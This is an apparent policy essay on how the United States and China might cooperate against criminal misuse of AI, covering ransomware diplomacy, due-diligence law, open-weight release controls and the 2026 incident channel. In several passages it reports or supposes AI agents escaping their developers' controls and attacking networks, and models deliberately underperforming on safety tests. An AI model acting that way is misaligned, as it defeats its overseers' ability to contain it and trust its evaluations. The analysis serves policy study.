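A similar promise about AI would be easiest to judge if it banned an act that outsiders could recognise whatever its purpose, such as disabling a hospital's computers. A promise not to use AI for commercial theft would lead to the same argument about motives. The case also provides some evidence that pressure works. China seems to have reduced its most conspicuous hacking while it faced indictments and possible sanctions, though nobody can separate their effect from that of the military reorganisation.

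### The REvil arrests

In May 2021 a ransomware attack shut down Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the American east coast. In ransomware attacks, criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment to release them. Weeks later another gang, REvil, attacked the meat company JBS, which paid $11 million. Many ransomware gangs worked from Russia, where the police mostly left them alone as long as they avoided Russian victims.

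President Biden met Vladimir Putin in Geneva on 16 June and gave him a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that should be off limits. The two governments set up expert talks, in which Washington passed on information about particular criminals. Biden did not claim that Putin had ordered the attacks, so the American request was for due diligence. In July REvil struck again through Kaseya, whose software other firms use to manage their computers, affecting up to 1,500 businesses. In September the deputy director of the FBI said he had seen no sign of Russian action against the gangs.

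On 14 January 2022, Russia's security service, the FSB, announced that it had acted on an American request and raided 25 addresses linked to 14 suspected members of REvil. It published film of the arrests and listed what it had seized, including 426 million roubles and 20 expensive cars. An American official said that one of the arrested men was responsible for the attack on Colonial Pipeline.

By Kydd's test, the arrests were much better evidence than a denial, because a state that valued these hackers would have lost something by arresting them. But Russia made the arrests while its troops were massing around Ukraine, and on the same day that hackers defaced Ukrainian government websites. Dmitri Alperovitch, who co-founded CrowdStrike, read the raids as diplomacy, a reminder of what Washington stood to lose if it imposed heavy sanctions over Ukraine. If Russia arrested the gang to win a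 favour, it could still leave the next one alone.

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February. In April a Russian security official said that the United States had withdrawn from the talks and closed the channel. Russian prosecutors went ahead with a reduced case, largely about stolen payment cards. Four of the men received between four and a half and six years in prison in October 2024. Another four received five years in June 2025, but the court released them because of the time they had already spent in custody.

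American officials could name the suspects, and the FSB could find them once ordered to look. Cooperation against someone who misuses a downloaded model would often fail at an earlier stage, because neither government would know who he was. If he had rented the computers he ran it on, though, a request for the hosting company's records could identify him, as long as the two governments were willing to help each other.

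### Which promises outlasted the war

Much cooperation of this kind, though not all, has ended when relations between the governments collapsed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recalls in *Melting Ice with the Peaceful Atom* that exchanges with the Soviet Union about reactor safety stopped after the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and resumed only after the summit of 1985. By the end of 2014, after the annexation of Crimea, Russia had ended most American help with guarding its nuclear material. In both cases the danger was as real as before, and both countries still had an interest in reducing it.

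But the line between the risk reduction centres kept working. In 2022, the year of the full-scale invasion, the United States sent 1,182 notices under New START, the treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons, and received 891 from Russia, in line with earlier years. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, and the United States stopped sending treaty notices that June. Gottemoeller and Zhukov report that even then both sides stayed committed to announcing missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, and technicians kept testing the line.

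The most likely reason is that a launch notice protects the country that sends it. Russia doesn't want American officers to mistake a test for an attack, especially when relations are bad. Arresting hackers mainly protects the other country, and the arresting state loses some people who might be useful in a war. Once Moscow had no hope of American favours, it had little reason to arrest them.

On this reasoning, Washington and Beijing could keep warning each other, even during a crisis between them, when a company's AI agents have escaped and may be attacking foreign networks, since the sender would be protecting itself from blame. They probably wouldn't keep helping each other catch criminals. If one agreement covered both, a quarrel over arrests might end the warnings too, so the governments would be wise to keep them separate.

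The centres have handled few notices about cyber security, which is a reason for caution. The United States and Russia extended the line to cyber incidents in 2013, and the American centre also exchanges cyber notices with other European states. From 2017 to 2022 the American centre handled almost 12,900 notices under New START and, by its director's figures, 26 about cyber security from all these countries together. A missile treaty sets out exactly when a notice is due, but governments rarely have to report a cyber incident and often have reasons to keep quiet about one.

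### What a state has to know

The law on what a state owes others when harm comes from its territory starts from a case about naval mines. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain took Albania to the International Court of Justice. The court never established who had laid the mines, but on 9 April 1949 it held Albania responsible. It said that every state has an obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate the rights of other states.

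The case depended on whether Albania had acted "knowingly". The judges refused to assume that Albania knew about the mines merely because they were in its waters. But they recognised that a victim can't easily collect evidence inside another state's territory, so they allowed Britain to rely on indirect evidence. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and experts found that lookouts on the coast would have noticed anyone laying mines. The court concluded that Albania must have known and should have warned the approaching ships.

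Britain had also swept the channel for mines without permission, partly to secure evidence, and the court found that this violated Albanian sovereignty. A government that breaks into computers in China to find out who attacked it might face a similar complaint. The court set Britain's compensation at about £844,000 in December 1949, but the two countries did not settle the matter until 1992.

In 2015 a group of experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, adapted the principle to computers. Their report to the United Nations set out a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts with information technology. Governments disagree about whether it reflects a binding duty. France and the Netherlands say it does, while Britain has said that state practice does not yet establish one for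 cyberspace. The norm may not cover a gang that robs a foreign bank purely for money, because strictly speaking only states and those acting for them commit internationally wrongful acts.

A follow-up report in 2021 explained that, under the norm, a state that learns of harmful activity on its territory should take reasonable steps, within its capacity, to end it. The state does not have to monitor everything on its networks. A warning from the victim therefore matters legally as well as practically, because a government that has been given the internet address of a server during an attack can no longer say it didn't know.

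If a government has to act only on dangers it knows about, it has an incentive not to look for them. A government that tests AI models before release learns what they can do, and would find it harder to plead ignorance later than one that tested nothing. Lawyers try to limit this advantage by asking what the state should have known. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but unofficial guide to the law of cyber operations, takes this approach. It is still unclear how much a government should know about a private company's model.

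A state is responsible for what private proxies do on its instructions or under its direction or control, but the International Court of Justice has made control hard to prove. In 1986 the court found that the United States had broken the law by arming and training the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. But it did not hold the United States responsible for the rebels' abuses, because nobody had shown that Washington had effective control of the operations in which they took place. Under that standard, a government could pay hackers and give them tools without being responsible for each attack they made, although its support might itself be unlawful.

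Due diligence is most useful when a victim can't prove that a government directed a gang, because the victim may still be able to show that the government knew about the gang and did nothing. The standard also suits states that once supported such groups but have changed their minds. The Los Angeles Times (1989) found it ironic that Moscow was seeking cooperation against terrorism after arming and aiding, directly or indirectly, some of the groups that Washington considered the worst offenders. Americans could ask the Soviet government what it would do next without first settling that history.

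### Could publishing a model break the duty?

Suppose a company in Shanghai publishes the weights of a model, and someone in Brazil downloads them and uses them to shut down a hospital in Spain. If Brazilian police know about the attack while it is under way and do nothing, Spain has a fairly ordinary complaint against Brazil. Its complaint against China is much weaker, because the attack didn't come from Chinese territory and publishing a model breaks no general rule of international law. The Chinese government may have known that someone would eventually misuse the model, but it didn't know who or where. Albania, by contrast, knew there were mines in a particular channel and that ships were heading towards them.

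Spain might do better with an argument based on cross-border pollution. In the Trail Smelter case, which ended in 1941, arbitrators held Canada responsible for fumes from a private smelter that damaged farms in the United States. Under draft articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state should assess and authorise hazardous activities in advance, and notify the countries they are likely to affect. By analogy, a government would have to make sure that somebody tested a powerful model before its release. But the articles apply only to harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. A hospital attack also differs from drifting smoke because a criminal has to decide to carry it out.

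The case for a breach would be strongest if a government's own tests had shown that a model could carry out serious attacks, and the government had the legal power to delay its release but did nothing. China's draft export rules for AI could make such a power easier to prove. Even then, a court would have to weigh the harm against the benefits to the many people who use the model honestly, and no court has yet decided a case like this.

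A government can do much less to exercise due diligence after a developer publishes a model's weights. It can still tell a hosting company on its territory to stop running the model for a known attacker, and it probably should once it has a credible warning. If the United States and China want a duty that applies before publication, they will have to write it themselves.

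## What can governments promise each other about open-weight releases?

Before a company publishes a model's weights, its government can order tests, ask for a delay or forbid the release. Nobody can recall the weights afterwards, so a promise between governments can keep the model from criminals only if it takes effect before release.

Outsiders can sometimes test a model shortly before they can download it. Moonshot, a Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Britain's UK AISI and America's CAISI published their assessment of its hacking ability on 23 July, and the weights came out four days later, according to Forkast. The test changed nothing because no agreement specified what result should stop a release.

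### Inspection without an invitation

AI governance researchers Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argued in The Wire China in June 2026 that open-weight models are an unusually promising subject for cooperation between the two countries, because researchers anywhere can inspect published weights and check whether a model meets a standard. With a closed model, a foreign government has to trust the developer or negotiate special access.

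American officials can test a DeepSeek model without asking anyone. They can remove its refusals to see what it can do, and Chinese officials who doubt the result can repeat the test on an identical file. Inspection was harder even under the Stockholm rules of 1986, because inspectors had to enter the host's territory. CAISI already tests Chinese models against American ones, and a think tank affiliated with the Chinese government has evaluated 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. Loke and Casper propose a joint working group of technical and policy experts, which could later write shared standards for high-risk models.

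Inspecting published weights makes a broken promise easy to catch. If Beijing promised that no Chinese company would publish a model able to build complete browser exploits, Americans could download each new model and test whether it can. Developers publish new models every few months, so a government that let them cheat would soon lose its credibility. But criminals would have downloaded the forbidden model too, so inspection can reassure a government about its rival's honesty without protecting anybody from the model.

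A dangerous model can also pass a safety test by chance. Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, it would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time (0.9^10), and testers might conclude that it couldn't complete the attack. With 40 attempts, the chance of seeing no success falls to about 1.5%. An attacker can keep trying for as long as they can pay for the computing. Some models might also do badly on purpose, a danger that Chinese safety guidance mentions.

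Attackers can change a model before they use it, but a simple test covers only the version the developer published. Loke and Casper acknowledge that people with limited computing budgets can improve open models and adapt them for harmful uses in biology and hacking. Testers should therefore try such changes themselves, though they can't try methods nobody has invented yet.

### Tests and advance notice

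The mildest promise would be that developers test powerful models before publishing them. After the release, the other government could run its own tests and compare the results with the developer's. If the developer first offered the model as an online service, the other government could also run some tests before the weights were released, though the model would probably still refuse harmful requests.

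It would be harder to tell how thoroughly the developer had looked for dangerous abilities. An independent evaluator working inside the company could help. Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that current Chinese rules give outside evaluators no continuing role while a model is under development.

Tests are more useful if they lead to repairs. Ding and Anderson report that before Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, it carried out security reviews and alerted organisations to vulnerabilities in their systems. Governments could ask every developer of a powerful open-weight model to do the same. Other governments could check with the organisations the developer had warned, although they wouldn't know about flaws it had found and kept to itself.

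Advance notice would be a small burden on developers. A government could announce a model's size, its planned release date and a summary of its test results, much as states announced military manoeuvres under the Helsinki Final Act. If weights appeared without notice, the other government would know that the promise had not been kept. A notice would give that government time to test the model and warn hospitals or power companies about the kinds of attack to expect. The notice shouldn't list unfixed flaws, because the receiving government's own hackers could exploit them.

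Moonshot already gives this kind of notice publicly. When it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it would publish the weights by 4 November, and it did. That was less than two weeks' notice. An agreement could make such notice mandatory and require a longer period.

### Taking hacking out of the training

A developer can also try to make a model worse at cyberattacks. Moonshot said it had removed cyber-related data from the material and practice tasks it used to train K3.1 Pro, while keeping general coding skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the cuts. Nobody has independently verified these results. Tencent also reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November.

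Even by Moonshot's own figures, its reduction of K3.1 Pro's ability looks modest. The model still did better than its predecessor and scored about nine-tenths as high as the version without the reduction. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, according to results in the Chinese technology publication ITHome, so a user who wanted the lost ability might only need to switch models.

In the same results, K3.1 Pro scored 74.7% on ExploitBench, the benchmark of Chrome flaws, close to the average that UK AISI and CAISI had measured for the leading American models in July. The comparison is rough because the testers may have used different settings, but it suggests that even after Moonshot deliberately weakened its model, the published version was about as good at building exploits as the best American models of the summer.

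Removing data from a model's training set is harder to undo than training the model to refuse. A user who strips out the refusals recovers knowledge the model already has. To add knowledge it never learned, the user has to gather the missing material and train the model further, though a model that programs well will probably learn quickly. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety firm Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing data strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness but is "not perfect".

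A government would struggle to check another government's promise that developers will remove data from their training sets. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that developers who publish weights usually keep their training data and training code private. Foreign testers can see only what the finished model does. The two governments would therefore do better to agree on what a published model must not be able to do, and leave the method to the developers.

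### A delay or a ceiling

Two governments could agree on a minimum interval, perhaps three months, between offering a model as a service and publishing its weights. Each could check the other's compliance by comparing the two dates. During the interval, defenders could use the model to look for flaws in their own software while the developer could still refuse service to suspicious customers. The interval would do much less good if only a few large companies used it to check their software.

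Alibaba went further and launched the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without the weights, so users can't download and customise the full version. Whatever Alibaba's reason, this keeps criminals from getting a private copy of the full model. It is a weaker signal of Beijing's intentions, because a company can also withhold weights to make customers pay for access.

The most demanding promise would be that no developer may publish weights above an agreed capability ceiling. Moonshot has set itself a loose ceiling, saying it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". But this ceiling rises whenever a closed model improves. Moonshot's own table gives GPT-6 Astra 100% on ExploitBench, so no open-weight model could score high enough on that benchmark to break the pledge.

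A fixed ceiling would rule out more. The governments might agree, for example, that nobody should publish a model that completes a particular 32-step network attack more than once in 100 attempts. Either side could test a model against that limit once it was published, or earlier if the developer first offered it as a hosted service. Developers would be tempted to tune their models to score just below the limit, so the governments would have to keep some of the tests secret from them.

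The ceiling would also need revision as defences improve, since the ability to exploit old flaws matters less once most people have fixed them. Diplomats might take a year to agree on a change, far longer than Z.ai took to go from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3.

### China's draft export rules

China has begun to develop controls that would apply when a model is released, though it acted alone and for several reasons. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, which proposes export bans or restrictions on 40 technologies, including 23 in AI. The public could comment until 15 November. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by the international law firm Akin, still described the scope of the controls as unsettled on 20 November.

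The draft would ban the export of AI technology that generates malicious code and changes it to evade detection, if the technology passes set thresholds and could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Exporters would need a licence for AI tools above a certain standard that help find software flaws. They would also need one for the weights and other core technology of any large model that was trained with at least 10^26 calculations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten for certain capabilities.

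The commerce ministry gave the danger from non-state actors as one reason for China's proposed AI technology export controls. In Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a spokesperson says that technologies such as automated malicious code could threaten both China and humanity if non-state actors or malicious entities acquired them.

For most open-weight releases, however, the draft would require little more than paperwork. The ministry plans to grant automatic licences for open-source releases of restricted technology, so a company could go ahead once it had registered. Technology that is already public would be exempt, which ChinaTalk notes gives companies a reason to rush out large models before the rules become final. Two governments negotiating a ceiling would create the same incentive, and might need a temporary freeze on the most dangerous releases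 while they talked.

The thresholds for large models are also a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. ChinaTalk found that no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the computing threshold, and that the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Only four recent Chinese models exceeded 2 trillion parameters. GLM-5.3 is good at hacking but has far fewer parameters, so it would need a licence only if it ranked in the top ten or met the test for a flaw-finding tool.

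The rankings can cover usage, training efficiency and safety, so a model might need a licence because it was exceptionally safe. A dangerous model could also drop out of the top ten, and out of this part of the rules, because other models had overtaken it.

One part of the system is already in force. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they export any of the listed technologies. Six days later, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could release models openly and license them overseas. That report was unverified (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*), but according to the financial news site Yicai, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange much the same about its own models. Its registration covered some recent models and some unreleased ones.

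Some news reports called these clearances state approval, but the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal cautions that registration is a different procedure from an export licence. A process that took six days at most and covered future models is very unlikely to have included thorough safety tests. It is still useful for reassurance because Beijing now learns of some planned releases in advance, and could pass that information on if it promised to notify Washington.

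### What Washington can offer

The American government would find even that promise difficult. Its AI Action Plan supports open models. Evaluation under the executive order of 2 June 2026 is voluntary, so Washington can't assure Beijing that every powerful American model will be tested. It could promise to pass on serious warnings from the tests that do take place. The order also directs agencies to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, which helps against dangerous models from any country.

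Officials have sometimes acted more forcefully on closed models. KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department, citing national security, asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later lifted the restrictions. The US government therefore has some influence over a developer when it is worried enough. But that request concerned who could use a service, and it offered Beijing no reassurance.

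A ceiling on open weights would also require Chinese companies to give up much more than American ones, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Loke and Casper write that Chinese policymakers value open models partly because they soften the effect of American chip controls, while American officials worry about losing control over the technology that open-model users build on. They warn that either side may be tempted to use safety standards against the other. If Washington wants Beijing to accept a ceiling, it will probably have to offer a concession on its closed models.

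### Who would lose from fewer releases

Defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that receive little attention. A small hospital can't count on being invited to a restricted programme like the one for Mythos Preview. If developers remove too much hacking knowledge from open-weight models, they may also weaken the tools the hospital could use to find flaws in its software. This is the best argument against broad cuts, although it is weaker for models that build complete attacks than for models that find and explain mistakes in code.

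Openness also keeps prices down. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens (small pieces of text) and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro. Anthropic charges $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1. Coinbase's chief executive says the cryptocurrency company halved its AI costs after moving to Kimi and GLM models. Low prices don't depend entirely on published weights, but customers can bargain better when they can run a model themselves or choose among several hosts.

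Countries without a leading developer have more to lose. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes how the draft could create uncertainty for Indian businesses that use models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. China's open-weight models have been downloaded more than 10 billion times, according to official Chinese figures cited in *Moonshot AI releases world's largest open-weight model by parameter count* (Mo and Wu, 2026). This suggests very wide use, although one person can account for many downloads.

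China's commerce ministry has said it supports AI development in the global South, and has promised easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. An agreement with Washington that cut off poorer countries would undermine that policy. Those countries might reasonably see it as two rich suppliers protecting their lead.

Many of these users don't need the largest models and couldn't easily run them. A ceiling that applied only to unusually strong hacking ability would leave smaller and less dangerous models available, which would preserve most of the benefits of openness. A general ban on large models would lose more of those benefits and still not cover a model like GLM-5.3.

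### What a rival cannot inspect

When a developer withholds a model's weights, criminals lose access, but the developer and perhaps its government keep it. A rival government may then worry less about criminals and more about what the other state is hiding.

K3.1 Pro shows how this could happen. American officials can download and test the version that scored 81.0% but not the one that scored 90.5%, and they have no way to confirm whether Moonshot kept the higher-scoring version or gave it to anybody. There is no public evidence that Moonshot passed it to the Chinese state, but an American official preparing for Chinese cyberattacks would probably worry more about the version he couldn't test.

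The draft export rules would ban the export of tools for malicious code, but they wouldn't stop Chinese agencies from developing or using them. Charles Li, chief analyst at TeamT5, told Bloomberg that Beijing increasingly sees advanced hacking abilities as strategic assets. ChinaTalk interprets the controls on large models mainly as a way to protect Chinese intellectual property, and the controls on cyber tools as a matter of state security. Washington could welcome the export limits and still fear the capabilities that remain in China.

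Chinese officials have reason for the same fear. Anthropic has worked with the American government to let a few organisations test the hacking abilities of its most advanced systems. American officials may see this as a sensible way to protect critical software, but Chinese officials may suspect that American agencies and their partners have a weapon that nobody else can examine.

Publishing weights would remove only part of this fear. A published model shows the least that its developer can do, and a government could always keep a stronger one secret. So when a company stops publishing, its rivals lose useful but incomplete evidence. I think this loss is worth accepting for the few models that make serious attacks much easier. Governments already have skilled hackers and something to lose from retaliation, whereas a release gives new abilities to people who may have neither.

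The developer could replace some of the lost evidence by letting the rival government's experts test an unpublished model on the developer's own machines, with the refusals switched off and no way to copy the weights. The experts could measure the model's hacking ability without helping that ability spread. But the developer would have to give people from a rival state access to its most sensitive systems, and the experts would have to believe the developer was showing them its strongest model.

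## What have the United States and China agreed, and does it cover non-state actors?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up an incident channel, a standing line each can use to warn or question the other about a serious AI event. Neither government mentioned non-state actors, such as criminals or terrorists, in what it published about the agreement, though Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary who leads the talks for Washington, had earlier cited such actors as a reason for holding the talks.

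### How the subject reached the talks

An earlier attempt at official talks on AI had failed. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue at a meeting near San Francisco in November 2023, and officials held a session in Geneva in May 2024. The American officials complained that China was misusing AI, and the Chinese officials complained about American restrictions. There is no public record of a second session.

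Unofficial experts then began to address the danger from non-state actors. The Brookings-Tsinghua essays on criminals and terrorists came out in January 2026, and a Tsinghua report followed in March. The subject appealed to diplomats because they could discuss a common enemy instead of each other's militaries.

During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Bessent said that talks with China would help keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". The two governments described the summit's result differently. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, Beijing announced an AI dialogue without giving a date, and Washington at first issued no similar statement. Trump told reporters that he had raised cybersecurity with Xi and that Xi responded by talking about American attacks on China. On Trump's account, the two presidents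 discussed hacking between their governments.

### Two short texts in September

On 20 September, Bessent negotiated with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. The Americans proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, as ABC News reported in *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026).

Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two sides had agreed on a dialogue and an "incident line". According to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, he said they would then discuss protocols so that they could agree on the leading dangers, "whether it's uncontrollable agents, whether it's non-state actors". Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* adds that these dangers would include the spread of cyber and biological weapons by non-state actors. Non-state actors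 had been a reason for the talks four months earlier, but the two sides left them for a later meeting.

Both governments published their results at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, on 25 and 26 September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the Chinese version in English.

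| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | Dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next session | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |
| Which incidents count | Not stated | Not stated |
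| Non-state actors | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The two versions are nearly identical apart from the name. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", and the White House said that both countries had agreed to use his term. Beijing kept writing "artificial intelligence". Its foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

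Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any human. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the channel presumably covers ordinary AI as well. But a government that wanted to avoid reporting an incident could argue that the model involved was too small to count as superintelligence. Incidents involving small models still matter, because a small model such as GLM-5.3-Flash can build a working exploit for about $20. The two governments could prevent this argument by defining an incident by the damage it does or threatens, regardless of the model's size.

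The Chinese government did report cooperation against criminals in another field, illegal drugs. Xinhua's Chinese summary of the summit says, in the point just before the one on AI, that police from the two countries had recently worked together on several cases involving new psychoactive substances and the chemicals used to make them, and had arrested dozens of suspects in both countries. So the two governments can work together against people neither of them controls, even while they compete. Drug investigators have an advantage, though, because traffickers have to ship chemicals, which leaves a trail that downloading a model may not.

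The incident channel was a fairly small first step, closer to what Washington wanted than to the broad rules, agreed by many countries, that Beijing has generally favoured. Lianhe Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？* reports that when a journalist asked whether the new arrangement reflected American thinking, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel, but that China was also willing to talk to the United States. The two governments may have left the harder question of what criminals should be able to download for later because they could set up the channel without agreeing on it.

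China's commerce ministry places the AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, with He and Bessent in charge, and counts the September exchange as its first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Bessent and He meet often, which should help. But the countries' trade truce was due to expire on 10 November, and they extended it by only two months. If the trade talks collapsed, the AI dialogue could easily collapse too.

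Xinhua's Chinese summary says that the two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, but doesn't connect it with AI. An AI incident that looked like a military attack would concern both lines, so someone in each capital would need to make sure that the people answering them gave the same account.

### What officials have said since

The channel still seemed unfinished after the summit. On 3 October, a week after the two governments announced it, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the notification system as an American proposal. On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the two countries were establishing the channel (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

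In the same speech Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That exchange could do more against criminals than the channel itself, because it concerns models they can't download yet. But it doesn't commit anyone to hold back a model that fails the tests.

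Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump also announced "joint guardrails" at a press conference.

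VOA found that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding on military decisions. Bessent's description of it is also ambiguous. A rule that humans must be involved in *any* military decision would cover a gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles, but a rule about *major* actions probably would not. It is also unclear how much a person has to do. An officer who approves a hundred targets in a minute is involved, but perhaps not enough to reassure anyone.

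The understanding applies only to governments. It is much broader than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, and the spread of AI weakens it more, because other people can do what it forbids even if both militaries comply fully. A terrorist group, for example, can buy small drones and let software choose the targets.

The only parts of this that both governments have put in writing are a dialogue, a date for its next session and an incident channel. Everything about protocols on non-state actors comes from Bessent's remarks in September. Xi's closest known comment on the subject came in his talks with Trump that month, when he said that the two countries could work together to prevent the misuse of AI. Li Yan, who heads the technology and cyber security institute at a Chinese state think tank, quotes this in an essay for the Hong Kong news site HK01. "Misuse" could equally refer to actions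 by criminals or by the American government.

After Shenzhen, none of Reuters, Bloomberg or VOA reported a new session of the dialogue or any rules for the channel. Reuters expected Trump and Xi to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could put the November understanding in writing and state the channel's purpose.

### Three incidents and one channel

When the channel was announced, it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what the two sides would tell each other, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The most specific description since then is in EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), which summarises Bessent's November plan as a channel for serious incidents "involving each country's superintelligence models". Reuters'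 account of the speech mentions serious incidents without limiting them to those models, so the two governments may not adopt that restriction. If they did, the channel would work well for accidents at large companies but badly for most attacks by criminals.

Suppose an American company is testing AI agents, and they escape its controls and break into a Chinese bank. The incident is serious and involves an American model, so the channel clearly covers it. Washington should warn Beijing as soon as it knows.

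A less dramatic escape might not qualify. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, American officials could have decided not to tell Beijing because a break-in at a private company did not threaten national security. Yet Chinese developers publish their models on Hugging Face and would have wanted to know. The public texts also don't settle whether a government should report agents that escape but do no damage. Reports of such near misses could be very useful to the other country's developers, who might be about to make the same mistake.

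Bessent wants AI companies to pay for such harm. He blamed OpenAI's management for the attack, "not a bunch of agents", and rejected the industry's requests for legal immunity. Liability gives companies a good reason to prevent accidents, but also a reason to say little about them until their lawyers have investigated. A warning to Beijing would therefore depend on companies having a separate duty to tell Washington quickly.

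If a gang in a third country downloaded a Chinese model and used it to lock an American hospital's files, Beijing could not warn Washington, because it would not know about the gang. The hospital would find out first, and Washington would call Beijing to complain or ask for help. Read literally, the channel might still cover the attack, because it involves a Chinese model.

Beijing also has a strong reason to reject the literal reading, because no government would agree to answer for everyone who has downloaded one of its country's models. The more natural reading is that each state gives warning about models its own companies or agencies are running, which would exclude the gang.

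Even on the narrow reading, one kind of warning could help defend against people who misuse downloaded models. A Chinese developer might discover after releasing a model that it has a dangerous capability that tests had missed. Beijing could then warn Washington, which would give hospitals and power companies some time to prepare before criminals made the same discovery.

The hardest incident for the channel to handle is one that nobody can explain. Suppose AI agents shut down part of China's power grid and investigators can't identify the model, as they couldn't after the attack on Taiwan's government in July. Neither country would know whether its own model was involved, so under Bessent's reported wording neither would have to call. Yet a call could do more to prevent a false accusation in this case than in any other.

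The September texts are more helpful here because they are vaguer. An attack by unidentified AI agents counts as an AI incident no matter who built them, so Beijing could use the line to ask about it. But Washington would have no stated duty to answer or share what it knew. If investigators could not tell whether the attackers had used AI, officials might argue about whether to use the line.

The nuclear agreement of 1971 avoided much of this difficulty by covering "any other unexplained incident" involving a possible detonation. Similar wording in an AI protocol would cover the attack on the power grid, and would cover the attack on the hospital for as long as nobody knew who did it. It would not make Beijing responsible for every criminal who uses a Chinese model.

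### Is it worth talking at all?

In the HK01 essay, Li Yan argues that the dialogue could help the two countries agree on limits and misjudge each other less often. Li says the dangers cross borders, so no country can manage them alone. The essay describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing ahead, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. Li observes that neither government wants to pause alone, even as more people call for a slowdown.

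If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, though, talking will not end it. Each government could promise to slow down and still gain by continuing in secret, so a promise would need some means of verification. By contrast, a government that warns the other side about an accident may embarrass itself, but it also avoids blame for an attack it did not order. Li's argument is therefore stronger for a modest incident channel than for agreed limits on AI.

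Many American doubts about cooperation also concern limits. The day after the state visit, Trump said that the United States did not want to merge its AI plans with China's and wished to keep its technological lead, Lianhe Zaobao reported in *中美同意建立AI对话机制*. After Shenzhen, Frudd reports, he was open to "reasonable" regulation but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". These are objections to slowing down American companies. Nothing the two governments published in September would do that, and a country can warn its rival when something escapes without slowing its own AI development.

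A more serious objection is that both governments may be content with talks that achieve nothing. The Geneva session in 2024 led to no agreement, and the two sides could meet for years without deciding what an incident is, while each cites the dialogue as proof that it is acting responsibly. The best answer would be a protocol with a clear trigger and regular tests of the communication line, like the tests between the American and Russian risk reduction centres.

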